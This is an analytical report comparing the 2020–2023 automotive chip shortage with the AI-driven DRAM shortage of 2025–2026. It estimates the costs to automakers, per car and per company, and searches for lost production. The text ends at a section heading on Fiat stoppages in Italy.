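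TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, told investors in January 2021 that its automotive customers were still reducing their demand in the third quarter of 2020 (*Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2021). Their demand suddenly recovered only in the fourth quarter, after other customers had filled many of TSMC's production lines. TSMC's revenue from car chips fell 7% in 2020, while its total revenue grew by more than 25%. Even after the rebound, car chips brought in 3% of its revenue and smartphone chips 51%.

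Chip orders were therefore still falling when car production had recovered. U.S. factories were back at their 2019 output from July to October 2020, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022). Before the pandemic, chips took three to four months from order to shipment, so the cars built that summer contained chips from stock or earlier orders. Chips that a supplier ordered in October would arrive in January at the earliest. U.S. car output fell below its 2019 level again in November and mostly stayed below it until August 2022.

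Cancelled orders are the usual explanation for the pandemic chip shortage. The Chicago Fed calls this explanation accurate but incomplete, because moving capacity back to cars would not have solved the problem. An average gasoline car contains more than 1,000 chips, and the consulting firm Roland Berger estimates that 95% of them come from older, "mature" production processes. Capacity for such chips was growing by about 2% a year, compared with over 10% for chips in general. They sell for little, so it is hard to recover the cost of building new factories for them. TSMC planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021, about 80% of it in its most advanced processes.

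Accounts differ on which chips were scarcest during the pandemic. S&P Global describes a shortage of analog chips, which regulate power or handle continuous signals such as a sensor's voltage. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021) found that the shortage largely involved logic chips, which process information. Both kinds were in short supply. S&P Global Mobility lists both microcontrollers and analog chips, and says almost all suppliers ran short at once, whereas earlier shortages had usually involved a single supplier or type of part.

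### Accidents in an industry with no spare capacity

Natural disasters made the pandemic chip shortage worse in 2021. In February, a winter storm in Texas cut off power to chip factories in Austin, including Samsung and NXP plants. The Chicago Fed lists the cold weather among the causes of the shortage, along with a drought in Taiwan and an earthquake in Japan.

On March 19, 2021, a plating machine caught fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company and one of the main makers of car microcontrollers. The fire burned for less than six hours and destroyed 11 machines, about 2% of the equipment in the building. But the building's two floors form a single production line, so Renesas had to stop all production there. Renesas estimated in *UPDATE 3* (2021) that it or its contractors could make about two thirds of the building's products elsewhere, though not all of them immediately,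 because demand for chips was already so high.

After a fire that lasted one morning, Renesas restarted the line on April 17 and reached its old output on June 24. It expected shipments to return to normal around the third week of July, about four months after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

In June, lockdowns in Malaysia disrupted the plants that package and test finished chips. The data firm IHS Markit cited this disruption in September when it cut its forecast for 2021 world car production by five million cars (Reuters, 2021). The third quarter was the worst of the shortage, with about 3.5 million cars lost by S&P's estimate.

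### How many cars automakers lost

S&P has published two totals for car production lost in 2021. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S gave no method for their figure of more than 10 million cars. In July 2023, S&P Global Mobility had put the loss at more than 9.5 million by comparing automakers' announcements with its own estimate of what they had planned to build. The same method gave losses of another 3 million cars in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023.

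The forecasting firm AutoForecast Solutions made a separate estimate by keeping a running count of the vehicles lost in announced shutdowns and slowdowns, according to The Truth About Cars' *Semiconductor Chip Shortage Could Affect 4 Million Vehicles* (2021). Argus Media's *Chip shortage could further trim US auto output* shows that the firm also compares losses with an original production forecast. In January 2022, it put the total for 2021 at 10.2 million vehicles, including about 3.1 million in North America, nearly 3 million in Europe and more than 3.6 million in Asia, according to SMM's *AFS:2021 annual global car production reduction of 10.2 million vehicles*. By April, its total for 2021 was 10.5 million, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Microchip Supply Shortage Continues to Hamper Vehicle Production* (2022).

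The two firms may agree partly because both compared automakers' announcements with a plan. If the plans were too optimistic, both estimates are too high. A rough check suggests that the estimates are plausible. IHS Markit expected the industry to build 75.8 million cars in 2021. Adding 9.5 to 10.5 million lost cars gives about 85 to 86 million, somewhat less than the 88 million or so that automakers built in 2019. By these numbers, the shortage reduced production by 11% to 12%.

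Other figures measure different things. The loss of 7.7 million cars and $210 billion in revenue reported in Auto Remarketing's *AlixPartners* is a forecast that the consulting firm AlixPartners made before the year was over. Its May forecast was half as high. The Chicago Fed's figure of 35 million cars compares 2020 through 2022 with 2019, so it includes the effects of factory closures in spring 2020 and shortages of other parts.

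### What the shortage looked like at Ford

In its spring 2021 earnings presentation, Ford said that it would lose half of its second-quarter production and that the Renesas fire had made the shortage worse (Richter, *Semiconductor Shortage Bites*). Ford was on course to have cut about 700,000 vehicles from its North American schedule by the end of the year, according to Ford Authority's *2021 New Vehicle Sales Projected To Increase Slightly Over 2020* (2021). A Ford dealer in Mahwah, New Jersey, who normally had 300 new cars on the lot, was down to about a dozen, according to a CNN account in KTVZ's *Biden official reveals the failure behind America's epic chip shortage*.

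Ford also built F-150 pickups and Edge SUVs without some of their electronic modules and parked them until the parts arrived. This kept the assembly lines moving, but Ford couldn't sell the vehicles in the meantime. General Motors sold some of its pickups without a fuel-saving module, which reduced their fuel economy by about one mile per gallon. Noble lists disabled features, plant shutdowns and higher prices as consequences of the pandemic shortage.

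### How over-ordering made the shortage worse

S&P Global lists hoarding and "order whiplash" among the factors that aggravated the crisis. Over-ordering can worsen a shortage even when every buyer acts rationally.

Longer delivery times lead to larger orders. A supplier that uses 100 chips a month and waits four months for delivery needs to have 400 chips on order at any time. If the wait grows to 12 months, it needs 1,200 on order, so it must order 800 extra chips even though it still uses only 100 a month. To the chipmaker, this looks like a surge in demand. Its backlog grows, it quotes an even longer wait, and its customers increase their orders again. In 2021 and 2022, the wait grew from three or four months to a year or longer, according to Phil Amsrud of S&P.

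Allocation gives automakers a second incentive to order more chips than they need. Suppose two automakers each need 500 chips to build 500 cars, and the chipmaker has only 800. If both order what they need, each gets 400, and together they build 800 cars. If one orders 1,000 and the chipmaker divides its output in proportion to orders, that automaker gets 533 chips and the other gets 267. Together they can then build only 767 cars, because the first automaker has 33 more chips than it needs.

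In the bullwhip effect, small changes in demand grow as they pass up a supply chain. Researchers have studied it since well before the pandemic. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), which presents software for simulating the effect, cites a 1997 paper on it.

It is hard to say how much of the pandemic shortage came from over-ordering. TSMC said in January 2021 that it expected customers to hold larger stocks than usual for some time. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve (2022) observed that chip shipments were well above their pre-pandemic trend, even though automakers still lacked chips. It attributed this partly to demand from makers of appliances and consumer electronics, and partly to automakers building more luxury, hybrid and electric cars, which contain more chips. Not every manufacturer was able to stockpile. CBS News' *Chip shortage cost U.S. economy billions in 2021* reported that some American manufacturers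 had less than five days' worth of chips left.

Buyers of memory have the same incentives in 2026, which may explain February's panic buying. Take-or-pay contracts like Micron's should discourage inflated orders, but they do little to deter buyers who can resell surplus memory at a profit.

### The two shortages compared

| | Pandemic shortage, 2020–2023 | Memory shortage since late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
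| Cause | Automakers cut orders, electronics companies took the capacity, and car demand returned early; accidents reduced supply further | AI data centers outbid other buyers for wafers, and memory makers are withdrawing older generations |
| Type of chip | Microcontrollers and analog chips from mature processes | DRAM, especially DDR4 and LPDDR4 |
| Share of cars affected | Nearly all models; about 11–12% of planned production lost in 2021 | Models with a cockpit or ADAS computer, and most of all those with a lot of memory |
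| Role of price | Paying more rarely produced chips in time | Buyers who pay more have mostly obtained memory so far |
| Possible substitutes | The same chip from another factory, after approval and if that factory has room | Another maker's chip of the same generation, after testing; a newer generation only after a redesign |
| Expected length | Six to nine more months, on a forecast from July 2021; in fact about two more years | Until 2028 or later on most forecasts |

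Price made less difference in 2021 because manufacturers couldn't quickly switch production from one kind of chip to another, even for more money. Each microcontroller has its own design, and the car industry has to approve each factory that makes it, which can take months, so Renesas could move only two thirds of its products after the fire. Memory makers can shift wafers between products more easily, so S&P Global considers the supply of DRAM more elastic, provided automakers pay. However, Huang (2026), in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*, reported in July that Chinese automakers were facing worse shortages as well as higher prices.

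The car industry is also a less important customer to the chipmakers involved this time. It buys most of the world's output of some analog chips, and the Chicago Fed writes that this used to let it dictate terms to suppliers. It buys only a small share of DRAM, so it can't do the same with memory makers.

Some automakers profited from the pandemic shortage. With few cars for sale, they could charge more and offer fewer discounts, and they put their scarce chips into their most profitable models. The memory shortage raises the cost of building a car without making cars scarce, so automakers don't have the same power to raise prices.

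The last row of the table gives reason to distrust forecasts of when a shortage will end. In July 2021, two economists quoted in the Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* (2021) gave their "best guess" that the shortage would subside within six to nine months. It was still going on in October 2022, when most forecasters didn't expect normal supply until late 2024. That was too pessimistic, since S&P considered the shortage mostly over by July 2023, when it estimated that there were enough chips for 22 million cars a quarter.

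### Why a one-dollar chip could stop any car

An automaker can build only as many cars as its scarcest essential part allows. If it has *S* pieces of a part in stock and each car needs *n* of them, then

number of cars = the smallest value of *S*/*n* among all essential parts

Suppose an automaker has all the other parts for 10,000 cars but only 7,000 of a one-dollar chip that each car needs for its window controller. It can finish only 7,000 cars. The other 3,000, which may be worth $100 million in total, lack $3,000 worth of chips. The automaker would gladly pay a hundred times the normal price, but the chip factory needs months to make more.

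The more different chips a car needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be unavailable. If a car needed 1,000 different chips, and each had an independent 99.9% chance of being in stock, all of them would be available only about 37% of the time. With five memory chips, the chance would be 99.5%. These percentages are only an illustration, because real shortages aren't independent and a car uses many chips of the same type. But they show why a shortage of basic chips, which are in nearly every system of nearly every car, was so much harder to manage than a shortage of one type of chip in two systems.

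A DRAM shortage most affects cars with a lot of computing because they need much more DRAM than other cars. S&P Global therefore calls this shortage "more selective" than the 2021 chip shortage.

But DRAM, like any other part, limits how many cars can be finished when it is the scarcest. An automaker can't finish a small car without the single 2 GB chip in its cockpit system, just as it can't finish a luxury car without its 64 GB. If the speedometer is on that system's screen, the automaker can't leave the system out, and it can't remove driver-assistance functions that the law requires. Amsrud's remark that companies like Tesla "can't build cars without DRAMs" therefore applies to many ordinary models as well.

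Production of cheap cars could even stop first. Memory chips are hard to interchange between systems, so production depends on whether the supplier has the exact chip that each unit was designed for. If one version of LPDDR4 runs out, production of a small car that uses it will stop, while a luxury car with LPDDR5 can still be built. S&P's description of the shortage as selective is sound for costs but less reliable for predicting which assembly lines would stop. S&P also qualifies its view that the DRAM shortage is mainly about cost, allocation and the mix of features, saying this is the case "at least initially".

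This objection shows that a stoppage is possible in almost any modern model, but not that one is likely. The maker of a basic car has a strong reason to outbid others for the little memory it needs. If the price of that car's DRAM rises from $10 to $40, paying the extra $30 is far better than losing the sale. An automaker can also track a handful of memory chips more closely than it could track a thousand chips of every kind in 2021.

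### The Nexperia dispute, and a shortage of basic chips in 2026

Automakers had already faced another chip shortage after the pandemic one, in the autumn of 2025, so it is imprecise to call the memory shortage the "second." Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by Wingtech of China, makes diodes, transistors and other cheap, basic chips. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company, and a court soon suspended its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. Honda had to stop or slow production in North America before China began to allow exports again in November.

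The Nexperia dispute arose because existing chips couldn't leave China, not because of AI or a lack of factories. S&P Global's *Navigating the upcoming automotive DRAM chip shortage* (November 26, 2025) described the industry as "just exiting the Nexperia crisis" when the DRAM shortage was already approaching. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected the DRAM shortage to be less dramatic than the 2021 crisis but potentially longer and more disruptive than the Nexperia dispute.

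In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech denies this (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). Officials appointed by a Dutch court to oversee Nexperia are looking for investors who might buy a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

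Nexperia now reports a different problem, caused by AI demand, which makes the memory shortage harder to separate from other chip shortages. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the company was "totally oversubscribed" because some competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centers. He said the car industry was suffering "quite heavily", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Jean-Marc Chery, head of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, also saw "many bottlenecks" as contract manufacturers and packaging companies turned away from car and industrial chips. Both men's companies sell such chips and benefit when customers worry about supply, but Chery said the trend was also a risk for STMicroelectronics, which its own factories only partly offset.

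AI demand may therefore be causing a shortage of the kinds of chip that automakers lacked in 2021, alongside the DRAM shortage. Stellantis said on November 2 that a lack of electronic components for engine control units had significantly disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy (Yang, 2026, *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy*). Engine controllers don't normally need DRAM, so the memory shortage is unlikely to have caused that disruption.

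## What dearer memory costs automakers and buyers

Automakers rarely disclose what they pay for memory. Ford and General Motors include it in totals with metals and freight, and Bosch combines it with other electronic parts in its estimates of the cost per car. A separate estimate of what the memory in a car should cost, starting with the price of the chips, helps in judging these figures.

### How far prices have risen

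The price of automotive LPDDR4 rose 70% in the year to January 2026. The 70% to 100% increase that Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S forecast for 2026 would come largely on top of that. Together, the two increases would make the memory about 2.9 to 3.4 times as expensive at the end of 2026 as at the beginning of 2025.

Gasgoo's June figures for memory costs per car are consistent with this. They imply an increase of roughly 125% to 145%, with half of 2026 still to come.

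Micron's profit margins suggest a steeper rise. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

In the quarter Micron reported in June 2025, its automotive and embedded unit had a gross margin of 26%. At that margin, a chip that costs $74 to make would sell for $100. A year later the margin was 79%, at which the same chip would sell for about $352.

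| Quarter reported | Gross margin of Micron's automotive and embedded unit | Implied price of a chip that costs $74 to make |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 26% | $100 |
| September 2025 | 31% | $107 |
| December 2025 | 45% | $135 |
| March 2026 | 68% | $231 |
| June 2026 | 79% | $352 |

This calculation assumes that production costs and the mix of products stayed the same. If costs fell by 10%, the last price would be $317. The unit also sells flash and supplies industrial customers, so the prices of car memory alone may have risen less. But the unit's revenue rose 57% on lower shipments in the quarter reported in March, so its average price must have risen by more than 57%. That is consistent with the 72% increase calculated from the margins.

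There are no comparable figures for car memory in the second half of 2026. If its price rose in line with TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM (13–18% in the third quarter and 10–15% in the fourth), it would end the year at 2.8 to 4.8 times its pre-shortage level. Counterpoint Research's August analysis of what memory costs the car industry used a 300% increase, apparently as an example rather than a measured price. That would make a chip four times as expensive, which is within this range.

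### How contracts delay the cost

Few automakers felt the whole increase in memory prices in 2026, because contracts and stocks of older chips delayed it. Suppose a tier 1 supplier builds 100,000 cockpit systems a year, each with $40 of memory. At the start of 2026 the market price of that memory rises to $100, but the supplier's contract guarantees the old price until the end of June. The supplier then needs three months to negotiate a higher price for its systems. From October the automaker pays 80% of the increase, the share UBS expected in February.

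| Period | Extra cost of memory | Paid by the supplier | Paid by the automaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2026 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| July–September 2026 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| October–December 2026 | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| All of 2027 | $6 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |

The automaker's extra cost is four times as high in 2027 as in 2026, even though the market price hasn't changed since the first day of 2026. Automakers can therefore expect higher memory costs in 2027 even if prices level off, as TrendForce thinks they might.

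Ford's finance chief, Sherry House, said in October that the memory shortage would raise chip prices moderately in 2026 and more significantly from 2027, according to JRJ's *Commodity Cost Headwind Grows to $2.5 Billion* (2026), a Chinese-language report. In July, House had told analysts that Ford was planning for four quarters of higher commodity costs in 2027, compared with three in 2026.

A long-term agreement doesn't necessarily fix the price. Some guarantee only a volume, and others limit how far the price can move. Counterpoint thinks the car industry probably remains exposed to high prices because of "compensation pricing", which is common in other memory markets. The term appears to mean that the customer makes up some of the difference when the market price rises above the agreed one. Buyers who sign a fixed-price agreement late may still be paying 2026 prices after the market has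 fallen.

### What the increase adds to a car

The added cost per car is the old value of its DRAM multiplied by the percentage increase in price. In S&P's 2025 figures, an average car in the smallest class had $24 worth of DRAM, and a high-end car had over $150 worth. A typical car had roughly $40 worth.

| DRAM per car in 2025 | Added cost if prices double | Added cost if prices rise 300% |
|---|---|---|
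| $24 | $24 | $72 |
| $40 | $40 | $120 |
| $150 | $150 | $450 |

The largest of these amounts is less than 1% of the price of a $50,000 car. Counterpoint similarly concluded that even a 300% increase in memory prices has an effect on total vehicle cost that is "not huge, though unwelcome". Memory is only a fraction of the cost of a car's components, whereas it is the largest part of a smartphone's.

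### Why Bosch's estimates are so much higher

Bosch expects far larger increases in 2027, according to company estimates that Yicai Global reported in November. The report also included remarks by Wu Yongqiao, who heads Bosch's intelligent driving and control division in China.

| Type of car | Added cost in 2027 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion car with basic Level 2 driver assistance | CNY 2,000–3,000 | $300–$450 |
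| Electric car with some advanced driver assistance and a better cockpit system | CNY 4,000–8,000 | $600–$1,200 |
| Car with Qualcomm's 8397 cockpit chip and ADAS | CNY 10,000–20,000 | $1,500–$3,000 |
| Highest specification for both driving and cockpit | CNY 20,000–25,000 | $3,000–$3,750 |

A 300% price increase adds $72 to the cost of a basic car with $24 worth of DRAM, and $450 to the cost of a high-end car. Bosch's estimates are four to six times as high for a basic car and about seven to eight times as high for a high-end car.

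Part of the gap arises because Bosch's estimates also include the higher prices of printed circuit boards and multilayer ceramic capacitors, the tiny parts that keep the voltage on a board steady. Every electronic unit in a car needs boards and capacitors, including the many units without DRAM, so they could explain a good part of the increase for a basic car. If they account for half of it, memory adds $150 to $225. For a car that had $40 worth of DRAM in 2025, DRAM prices would have to rise by about 375% to 560% to add that much, which is high but conceivable for 2027.

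Boards and capacitors are a less convincing explanation for the most expensive cars, because half of Bosch's estimate would be at least $1,500. S&P's $150 was only a lower limit, so these cars probably contain more than $150 worth of memory. At the 2025 price of roughly $2.50 to $2.80 per gigabyte, the DRAM in a car with 100 GB cost $250 to $280. A 300% increase would add $750 to $840, only about a quarter of Bosch's figure.

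The rest of the gap may come from the price Bosch assumes. In late November, DDR5 for PCs cost about $30 per gigabyte on the spot market, more than ten times what automakers were paying for memory in 2025. At that price, 100 GB would cost about $2,700 more than in 2025, and the 16 GB in a typical car about $440 more, both close to Bosch's estimates. Yicai Global gives no breakdown, so this is a guess, but Bosch's figures would fit an automaker that has no price protection and pays close to the spot price in 2027.

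Xiaomi's experience suggests that large increases are possible. Lei Jun said in January that memory was adding thousands of yuan, or at least about $300, to the cost of each SU7, and that was well before memory prices reached their autumn level. However, Gasgoo's June figures put the increase for mid-range and high-end cars at only $50 to $130.

A rough industry-wide average is also lower than Bosch's estimates. If car memory, including flash, kept its 2025 share of total memory sales, the industry would spend about $20 billion more on it in 2026, or a little over $200 for each of about 97 million cars. Bosch's lowest estimate is at least $300, but it is for a later year and includes other parts.

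Bosch also has an interest in high estimates, since it is asking automakers to pay more for its products. Its figures are best read as what a badly protected automaker might face in 2027. The calculation that assumes a 300% increase is closer to what most automakers were probably paying at the end of 2026.

Yicai Global also cites research by HSBC and UBS, which expect higher prices for lithium, semiconductors and metals to add CNY 6,000 to CNY 14,000 ($900 to $2,100) to the cost of a medium-sized smart electric car. Bosch estimates an increase of CNY 4,000 to CNY 8,000 for a comparable car, excluding aluminum, copper and wiring harnesses. The two estimates would be consistent if lithium and metals add another CNY 2,000 to CNY 6,000.

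### What the companies report

Wu's figure of about €2 billion in added costs for Bosch covers only memory, unlike the per-car estimates. It applies to the whole group, which also makes household appliances and power tools, and Wu didn't specify the period. The amount is plausible, since it equals about 11% of the extra $20 billion estimated above and Bosch is one of the largest suppliers to the car industry. Wu expected added costs at his own business in China to reach several billion yuan, or hundreds of millions of dollars.

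Denso reported lower profits for the first half of its 2026 fiscal year despite higher revenue. It attributed the decline to the cost of memory and other components (Chiang, 2026, *Denso sees profits hit by memory costs, seeks price pass-through*). Denso has a supply agreement with Micron, so its results suggest that such agreements do more to secure supply than to hold down prices.

General Motors expects about $2 billion of "commodity inflation" in 2026. EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026) notes that the company's October earnings presentation includes logistics and DRAM in this total. GM gives no separate amount for memory and mostly cites other costs when explaining the increase. When it raised the forecast in April from at most $1.5 billion to as much as $2 billion, finance chief Paul Jacobson cited aluminum, steel, transportation and logistics, according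 to Bloomberg's *GM Warns 'Across the Board' Inflation to Put a Damper on Profit* (2026). In October he again singled out steel, aluminum and logistics, saying their costs had risen sharply over the previous two months.

Suppose an automaker builds 4 million cars a year with $40 worth of DRAM in each. A 300% price increase would add $480 million a year to its costs, or $384 million if suppliers absorbed a fifth of the increase. That would be a substantial expense, but less than a fifth of a $2 billion total. Contracts would reduce it in the first year.

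Jacobson also warned that commodity costs could reduce GM's 2027 profit by $2 billion if they don't ease, according to *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*, a Reuters report published by KSL. GM assumes in its outlook that these costs will moderate, and it expects better results in 2027 than in 2026.

Ford's forecast of its 2026 commodity costs has risen faster. In July, House expected these costs to reduce the year's profit by just over $2 billion. Only about $500 million of that had come in the first half, and she expected another $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion in the second, according to the transcript of Ford's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). She also saw "a little bit of softening" in commodity prices that might help in 2027.

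In October, Ford raised its cost forecast to nearly $2.5 billion, citing copper, steel, fuel and chips, according to trend.at's *Ford übertrifft Gewinnerwartungen trotz hoher Rohstoffkosten* (2026). The war in Iran was also raising freight and material costs, so chips can't account for the whole revision.

Ford expects $2 billion in added costs from commodities, chips and shipping in 2027, probably on top of its 2026 costs. The source, a one-sentence Chinese news flash, Eastmoney's *Ford Expects a $2 Billion Headwind in 2027* (2026), doesn't specify which year Ford is comparing with, but Ford normally compares each year with the one before. If it were comparing 2027 with 2025, $2 billion would mean that costs were falling from their 2026 level, and House said in October that commodity costs would still rise considerably in 2027.

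| Company | Amount | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | About €2 billion | Not specified; reported November 2026 | Memory, for the whole group |
| GM | About $2 billion | 2026 | Commodities, logistics and DRAM |
| GM | $2 billion if costs don't ease | 2027 | Commodity costs |
| Ford | Nearly $2.5 billion | 2026 | Metals, freight and chips |
| Ford | $2 billion, probably on top of 2026 | 2027 | Commodities, chips and shipping |

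News reports that give the GM and Ford totals as the cost of the memory shortage therefore overstate it, probably several times over.

### Who pays

Suppliers are trying to pass the increase on. Denso plans to charge its customers for some of the added costs when necessary. Suppliers have little chance of getting a lower price from memory makers. According to Wu, Samsung, Micron and the Chinese company CXMT all charge the same prices worldwide, which "means no one can negotiate". If he is right, Chinese automakers can't save money by buying from a domestic memory maker, although doing so may help them get enough chips. Large customers may still have better contracts than small ones.

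Automakers can try to recover the cost from buyers. BYD, the Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, raised its prices for driver assistance by 20% in July, as Morales reported in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (2026). If an option cost CNY 10,000, the buyer would pay another CNY 2,000, or about $300. That would roughly cover the added cost of building a driving computer with 32 GB of memory, which would be $240 to $270 after a 300% increase in memory prices.

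Driver assistance is a sensible place to raise prices because its computer contains much of a car's memory. Raising prices there also lets an automaker keep the advertised prices of its basic models, which buyers compare, unchanged. In the same week, DIGITIMES's *AI-driven DRAM surge hits EV costs, forcing Chinese automakers to rethink pricing* (2026) described the pressure on other Chinese companies to reconsider their prices.

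But Chinese car buyers as a whole haven't been paying more. The average retail price of electric and plug-in hybrid cars fell 16%, from CNY 184,000 in 2023 to CNY 154,000 in October 2026. Some of the drop may reflect a shift toward smaller cars. With sales also falling, an automaker that raises prices risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

American automakers have had more room to raise prices. In July Ford expected prices across the US industry to rise by about 0.5% in 2026, and by October it expected about 1%, according to *Ford Earnings*, a research note by Whiston (2026) for the investment firm Morningstar. A 1% increase adds $500 to the price of a $50,000 pickup, slightly more than the $450 that a 300% increase would add to the cost of $150 worth of DRAM. But demand for pickups was strong, and metals and freight had also become more expensive, so the rise in vehicle prices isn't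 necessarily due to memory.

Higher prices also covered only a small part of Ford's costs. In the third quarter they added $100 million to its operating profit, while commodities, the start of production of a new pickup line and investment in electric vehicles together reduced it by $700 million. Ford was on track to save $1 billion on materials and warranty claims in 2026 but planned to spend the savings on new electric models and its energy storage business. Ford expects about the same profit in 2027 as in 2026, and Whiston expects commodity costs to be a major issue for all automakers in 2027.

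### A small share of the price, a large share of the profit

Counterpoint and Bosch reach different conclusions partly because Counterpoint compares the increase with the cost of the whole car, whereas Wu and other speakers at the forum where he gave his figures were worried about profit. China's car industry had a profit margin of 3.3% in the first three quarters of 2026. Companies that build complete vehicles had a margin of only 1.5% in the first half, their lowest first-half margin in ten years.

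At a margin of 1.5%, an automaker earns about CNY 2,300 on a car that sells for the average CNY 154,000, and probably less, because the retail price includes the dealer's margin and taxes. A 300% increase on $40 worth of DRAM adds about CNY 800 in costs, over a third of that profit. The added cost of CNY 4,000 to CNY 8,000 that Bosch estimates would turn the profit into a loss. The 1.5% margin already reflects some of the higher memory prices, so only increases since the first half would reduce it further. Chinese automakers have also been cutting prices for years, which has reduced the margin more than memory has.

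A vice president of a leading Chinese automaker gave Yicai Global a similar example. If the average cost per car rises by CNY 5,000, a company that sells 300,000 cars a year spends another CNY 1.5 billion a year. To recover that from buyers, it would have to raise an average price of CNY 154,000 by more than 3%.

The same increase matters much less to General Motors. Its adjusted operating profit was $4.1 billion on revenue of $50 billion in the third quarter, a margin of about 8%. At that margin, a $50,000 pickup earns $4,100, and an extra $450 for memory would take about 11% of that. The $120 increase for a typical car would take about 3%. Counterpoint's "not huge" is a fair description for GM. But for a Chinese automaker that earns 1.5% and puts a powerful computer in every car, even an increase well below Bosch's estimates could make the difference between a profit and a loss in 2027.

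## Whether car production has been lost

As of early December 2026, no automaker was confirmed to have stopped an assembly line because it lacked memory chips. World car production fell short of most earlier forecasts, but forecasters mainly blame weak demand in China and the war in Iran. There is little evidence about Chinese automakers. Higher memory costs can also reduce output without closing a factory.

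### What forecasters expected

In January 2026, UBS analysts led by David Lesne warned that disruptions could begin in the second quarter. Lesne "would not rule out some material downside risk" to global vehicle production, according to Carrier Management, an insurance industry publication. UBS considered Visteon and Aumovio the most exposed suppliers. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a similar warning from the bank Wells Fargo. But by late February, Lesne thought shortages were more likely in one to two years than immediately.

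S&P published differing views within three months. In December 2025, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected no effect on the production of light vehicles (cars, SUVs, pickups and vans), apart from "anecdotal disruption". In a January list of market trends, S&P Global (2026) warned that a price jump of 70–100% could cause panic buying and production disruptions "across the industry". But in its outlook for the year, also from January, S&P Global (2026) expected automakers to avoid interruptions by absorbing higher costs. It forecast that world production would slip by 0.4%, from 92.9 million vehicles in 2025 to 92.6 million. In February, S&P Global advised dealers to tell customers that the problem was chip allocation and cost, "not a production stoppage".

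Most of these warnings are only about what could happen, so almost any outcome would be consistent with them. The December forecast is easier to test because a large loss of production would prove it wrong. It has been right so far, even though S&P Global acknowledged in May that memory prices had risen faster than expected.

### Panic buying

Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S thought panic buying was the most likely cause of any disruption in 2026. They and MS Hwang of Counterpoint had seen signs of panic buying by February, but gave no quantities.

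The one available figure on stocks doesn't suggest widespread hoarding. SemiMedia reported in May that car and industrial buyers' DDR4 stocks had fallen to six to eight weeks of supply, so buyers as a group were using up their chips. They may still have been ordering far more than they needed and not receiving it, or a few companies may have hoarded while the rest ran down their stocks.

Low stocks make a brief disruption more likely. A supplier with 31 weeks of chips can keep working through a two-month delay in deliveries, but one with six weeks would run out before the delay ended. International news outlets might not cover a stoppage of a few days at one plant, so S&P could be right about isolated disruptions even if nobody has reported any.

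### The search for a stopped assembly line

Three general searches of English-language news and websites found no automaker, supplier or union saying that a lack of memory had stopped or slowed a plant. The searches covered mainly headlines and summaries, and didn't go through individual companies, suppliers or unions. Huang reported in July that Chinese automakers were facing sharper shortages, and searches in English could easily have missed a stoppage at one of them.

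A long stoppage at a large Western or Japanese automaker would be harder to miss. Such companies have to explain poor results to investors, and they readily say when a part was missing. The search did find several production cuts, but the companies gave other reasons for them.

| Automaker and plants | Dates | Vehicles lost | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, Suzuka and Yorii (Japan) | Closed January 5–6, reduced output from January 7 | No figure found | Shortage of automotive chips, with Nexperia's supply in question |
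| Toyota, plants outside Japan | Through February 2027 | About 100,000 | Shipping problems from the Middle East conflict, weaker demand |
| Stellantis, Sochaux and Rennes (France) | October 22 or 23 to October 30 | No figure found | Shortage of long-range batteries |
| Stellantis, Pomigliano d'Arco and Mirafiori (Italy) | Autumn, possibly through December | No figure found | Shortage of a component for an engine control unit |

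SemiMedia's *Chip shortage forces Honda to halt and cut output* (2025) reports the Honda case, and Japan Herald's *Toyota to further cut overseas output amid supply disruptions, weak demand* reports the Toyota case. Evertiq's *Stellantis to suspend production in France and Italy* (2026) reports the French closures.

The search didn't establish the cause of some other declines, so they can't be counted as memory losses without further evidence. Carscoops' *Toyota Is Cutting RAV4 Production While Dealers Count Stock In Hours* (2026) reports a production cut in June to a model that dealers could hardly keep in stock, which suggests some kind of supply problem. Mitsubishi's world output fell 18% in October, to 67,829 vehicles, about 15,000 fewer than a year earlier (Youd, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s global output plunges 18% in October*). Honda's fell 2.3%, to 298,619 (Youd, 2026, *Honda’s global output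 drops 2% in October*).

UBS had named Rivian and Tesla as more exposed than Ford or General Motors. Levin's *The AI Boom Is Making Ordinary Car Parts Harder To Get* reports that Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said in November that the company was spending an "enormous amount of time" on memory. Rivian's executives described memory and circuit boards as more expensive and harder to find. These remarks point to a serious supply problem, but they don't establish that an assembly line stopped.

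### The Fiat stoppages in Italy

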